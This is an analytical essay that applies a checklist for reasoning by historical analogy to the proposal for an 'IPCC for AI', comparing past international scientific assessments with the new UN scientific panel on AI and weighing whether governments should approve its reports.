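Neustadt and May's routine is good for exposing presumptions, and Morse's framework for separating the parts of an institution, but neither covers how to search for cases. The following list combines both with advice from comparative historians.

1. State the decision, who will make it and by when. Sort what these people believe into known, unclear and presumed.
2. Write the criterion for a relevant case before naming any cases, and leave the outcome out of it.
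3. List the candidate pool, including the obscure cases.
4. Name the mechanism that produced the past outcome.
5. Look for negative cases.
6. Record the disanalogies, and say which lesson each one weakens.
7. Write down what the analogy predicts, and what result would change your mind.
8. Drop one feature or one case at a time, and see whether the lesson reverses.

The order of the checks matters most at the start, because someone who already has the IPCC in mind will write a criterion that the IPCC meets. The "IPCC for AI" proposal is a good one to try the checks on because governments have acted on it.

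### How the climate panel works

The IPCC's member governments decide what its reports will cover. Governments and observer organisations nominate scientists, and an elected bureau selects the authors, who work unpaid. The authors write several drafts and must answer comments from outside experts and governments. The 2021 report on the physical science drew more than 78,000 comments. Government delegates then approve a short summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus. The authors attend and can refuse any wording that contradicts the full report. In 1995 delegates argued at length over one adjective before agreeing that the evidence suggested a "discernible" human influence on the climate.

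Oweke writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that an IPCC cycle takes six to seven years. But a government finds it hard to disown a text that its own delegates approved. Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, thinks such bodies succeed when they balance political legitimacy against scientific credibility, because too much government involvement damages the science and too little leads officials to ignore it.

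The IPCC's authority has at least two other explanations. The science was unusually solid, because physicists had understood the greenhouse effect since the nineteenth century and researchers had measured carbon dioxide in the air continuously since 1958. Negotiators were also waiting for the IPCC's findings. In December 1988, before the IPCC had published anything, the UN General Assembly asked it to consider what a climate convention might contain. The panel's first report came out in 1990, and governments adopted the convention in 1992.

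The consensus rule stops governments from disowning a report, but it also lets a few of them delay it. Many developed countries, small island states and the poorest countries want the next set of reports by 2028, in time for a UN review of climate action. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted, saying that rigour and wider participation need more time. In October 2026 the sixth session in a row ended without a timetable, according to bianet's *Holding climate science hostage* (2026), by a researcher who has worked on IPCC reports for three decades. On December 4 governments agreed on the 2027 budget but put off the timetable again, according to Down To Earth's *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (2026).

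### The checks applied

Whether to create an IPCC for AI was an open question until August 2025, when the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Both critics and supporters called it an "IPCC for AI", according to Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025). The founding resolution left the panel to write its own rules, so the narrower question now is whether governments should approve the text of its annual reports, as they do at the IPCC. The next report will inform a UN meeting in New York in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report*.

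It is well known that a handful of companies train the most capable models, but unclear how quickly the dangers are growing. Supporters of the IPCC model presume that governments have failed to act because they lack agreed facts. Climate history gives some reason to doubt this, since governments accepted the IPCC's reports for decades but acted slowly. bianet cites a UN estimate that current policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming. An AI panel could gain as much authority as the IPCC and lead to just as little action. Anyone drawing a lesson from the IPCC therefore has to specify whether it concerns authority or action, and the IPCC is much better evidence for authority.

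A fair criterion for relevant cases is "bodies that assessed the evidence on a problem shared by many countries, for use by their governments". "Scientific bodies that governments listened to" would be less fair because it selects on the outcome. The part of LawAI's review on scientific consensus-building is a convenient place to start collecting cases. The table has six cases that meet the criterion.

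| Assessment | Governments approved the summary | Treaty talks relied on it | Gained wide authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, 1986 | No | No | No |
| IPCC, 1988 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ozone assessment panels, 1989 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Global Biodiversity Assessment, 1995 | No | No | No |
| International agricultural assessment, 2008 | Yes | No | No |
| IPBES (biodiversity), 2012 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

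The advisory group is the most useful negative case because it worked on the same problem as the IPCC at almost the same time. Its members were capable scientists, but governments had not appointed them, and the group faded once the IPCC began work. This seems to support the view that government involvement was the mechanism behind the IPCC's influence. Researchers writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2024) similarly recommended that member states be deeply involved in a UN report on AI, to give its conclusions political legitimacy.

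The agricultural assessment and the ozone panels both count against that explanation. Governments negotiated the agricultural assessment's summary too, but the United States, Canada and Australia did not fully endorse it, and nobody repeated the assessment. No government approves the ozone panels' reports line by line, but the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals requires its members to review their controls regularly using the panels' findings, and they have tightened those controls several times.

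Authority matched a role in treaty talks in all six cases, but matched government approval in only some. The first match could be chance. If three of the six cases shared a feature that had no effect, it would match all three successes one time in 20, and trying two such features raises the chance of an accidental match to about one in ten. Treaty negotiators might also rely on a body because it already has authority, though that seems less likely for the IPCC and the ozone panels, since governments gave both their role before either had published a report. A bigger weakness is that the six are cases specialists often discuss, and the scores in the table were given with hindsight.

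Dropping one case at a time distinguishes the two lessons. Without the ozone panels, two of the three bodies with government approval gained authority and neither of the two without it did, so approval would look necessary. Someone who forgot the ozone panels would give the UN the wrong advice. The link with treaty talks holds whichever case is dropped. Scientific uncertainty about a global problem, the feature that usually leads people to the IPCC, doesn't explain the differences in influence, because all six bodies dealt with such a problem and three had little influence.

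Several differences between AI and climate change remain. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues point out in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that AI's effects are harder to measure and predict, and more entangled in rivalry between states. That makes firm findings that every government accepts less likely. AI also changes faster. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks would become three to eight times as long from one annual report to the next. This speed is a strong reason not to copy the IPCC's timetable, but hardly a reason to reject a panel.

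The two cases also differ in who holds the evidence. Climate scientists mostly publish their data, whereas AI companies hold the newest information about their models. According to the paper for the Carnegie Endowment, the resulting trade-off is that insisting on peer-reviewed research excludes the most current evidence.

### What governments have built

Neither of the two international assessments of AI is a copy of the IPCC. The older one began when the British government led 28 countries and the European Union in launching a scientific report on advanced AI. An interim version came out in 2024 and a full one in January 2025, according to the UK government's *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI*. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, chairs the report. Governments nominated advisers, but the writers decided the content. Pouget and colleagues thought the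 assessment had accomplished a lot in a short time, but with a narrow scope, few stakeholders and a short mandate.

The second edition, the *2026 International AI Safety Report*, covers misuse, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole. The report says there is not yet enough data to establish whether attackers or defenders have gained more from AI in cybersecurity, according to *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns* in Kenya's The Standard. This is useful for governments to know, because people on both sides of the argument over publishing model weights assume an answer.

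The UN panel has a wider scope, from children's rights to farming. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa are its co-chairs. It adopted the IPCC's motto of being relevant to policy without prescribing it. But Oweke recounts that during the negotiations, developing countries asked for a modest role for governments in guiding the panel, and richer countries fervently opposed any channel for government influence. Four of the members work mainly for large American technology companies, so the panel's independence from industry may be harder to defend than its independence from governments.

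The panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report in July. Members affirm a "broad consensus" but need not endorse every point. In September, about two months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, the panel published a brief on it. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that around 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in the period examined. The panel concluded that the incident gives no assurance that people can reliably control AI agents.

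Advocates of an IPCC for AI did not say in advance what it would achieve or by when. The predictions in the table are reconstructed from the analogy, so they too have the benefit of hindsight.

| Prediction from the IPCC | State in early December 2026 | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Experts from rival states can agree on a text | Members from the United States, China, Russia and Iran shared one report | Yes, though loosely |
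| Reports take years | The first took four months | No |
| Published research is enough to work from | Much of the key evidence is inside companies | Only in part |
| Governments fight over wording and dates | They have no say over either, and argue elsewhere about the UN's role | Not in that form |
| Rival governments accept the findings | The United States rejects global control of AI | Unsettled |
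| Treaty talks use the findings | No treaty talks have begun | Not yet |

The prediction about speed failed because the panel's founders had seen how slow the IPCC was and deliberately departed from its model. The drawback is that the thematic briefs, as Oweke notes, receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. The brief on Hugging Face is the one that attracted attention, and an error in a brief could damage the panel before its first full report.

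Nobody can yet say whether governments will accept the findings. In September President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, according to the Center for AI Safety's *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*. He was objecting to control rather than to the science, so better evidence might not change his position. The brief can hardly have persuaded the leaders who joined Finland and Norway in calling for an international institution, since they joined on the day it came out. Soon afterwards, the United States and China announced their own dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

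A supporter can fairly reply that the IPCC needed two years to get from its first report to a treaty, and that the UN panel has had five months. That two-year interval also suggests a date for answering Alexander's question. If by the end of 2028 no negotiation or standing body is obliged to take up the panel's reports, its supporters should doubt that it will follow the IPCC's path.

On the narrower decision, the checks count against line-by-line government approval. The ozone panels didn't need it, it didn't rescue the agricultural assessment, and the need for consensus is delaying the IPCC now. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed, as a compromise, that an advisory council seek consensus on the final report and fall back on a two-thirds vote, so that no single country could block it. But a two-thirds vote is hard to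 win when opinion is split. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that in November a UN committee approved a draft on the UN's role in AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. That is 58% of those who voted for or against, so the draft would have failed under a two-thirds rule.

Governments might later defend a report they helped write, and they can ignore one they had no part in. This is the argument for having them approve the text, and it gives some merit to the developing countries' request for a role. Letting governments help choose the questions, as the IPCC's members do, could meet that request without giving them a vote on the answers.

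Panel member Qinghua Lu cited other precedents for safeguards. Aviation, medicine and cybersecurity learned to manage high-risk systems through incident reporting and independent scrutiny, Lu said in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, though these may not be enough for AI agents. The UN panel badly needs somebody to collect evidence, and it can use aviation as the model for that and the IPCC as the model for assessing what is collected.

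### Too slow, too easy to game, and hardly tested

Officials in a hurry may still have time for the eight checks. The swine flu decision had to be made in about two weeks, and Loke's search for cases of self-governance took roughly 20 to 40 hours, which one person could manage within a week. With only an afternoon, officials could probably catch the worst errors by listing the presumptions, looking for a single negative case and asking Alexander's question.

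The harder problem is that advocates can game these checks. They can choose the IPCC privately, write a criterion that leads to it, and then present the search as open. They can also list many disanalogies and call them all minor, much as McGeorge Bundy found good reasons to dismiss the French defeat in Vietnam. Publishing the criterion and the whole pool of cases, as MIRI did with its notes, lets critics redo the work. Having an opponent of the proposal choose the negative cases is better still. Neither measure helps if the decision-maker has already made up their mind.

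Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2024) observed that people who list institutional models for AI have seldom examined the models' relevance in detail. Even fewer have tested whether doing so improves decisions. Forecasts made with Green and Armstrong's structured analogies were more accurate than unaided judgement across eight conflicts, but the experts who made them did not use most of the checks above.

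Other evidence concerns single steps. In a 1984 experiment, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave students with strong views on the death penalty two studies with opposite results. The students rated the study that agreed with them as better, even when told to be fair. The bias largely disappeared when the researchers instead told students to ask whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had found the opposite. Looking for negative cases is a similar exercise.

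In a forecasting tournament that American intelligence agencies sponsored from 2011, Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and their colleagues randomly assigned some volunteers to about an hour of training. It taught them, among other things, to look for groups of comparable past cases. Over the following year, the trained volunteers were roughly 6% to 11% more accurate than untrained forecasters. This is the best evidence that a short procedure can improve judgement about world politics, although most of the questions had answers within months and the training covered several skills.

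Some formal methods do not help. Intelligence agencies teach analysts to list rival explanations and score each piece of evidence against all of them, a method similar to a checklist for analogies. David Mandel and colleagues gave 50 analysts a test problem and had half of them use this method. The analysts who used it were no more accurate than those who did not.

Medicine has tested checklists on a much larger scale. When eight hospitals around the world introduced a surgical safety checklist, deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. But when the Canadian province of Ontario had its hospitals adopt one, researchers found no significant fall, possibly because many surgical teams ticked the boxes without changing what they did. Officials could likewise fill in a list of disanalogies without changing how they use the analogy.

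Researchers could test the whole list of checks with the method Green and Armstrong used. They could disguise past proposals for international bodies, such as the six assessments above, and ask officials to predict which would gain authority. One group of officials would get a famous precedent, a second would get the precedent and the checks, and a third would get neither.
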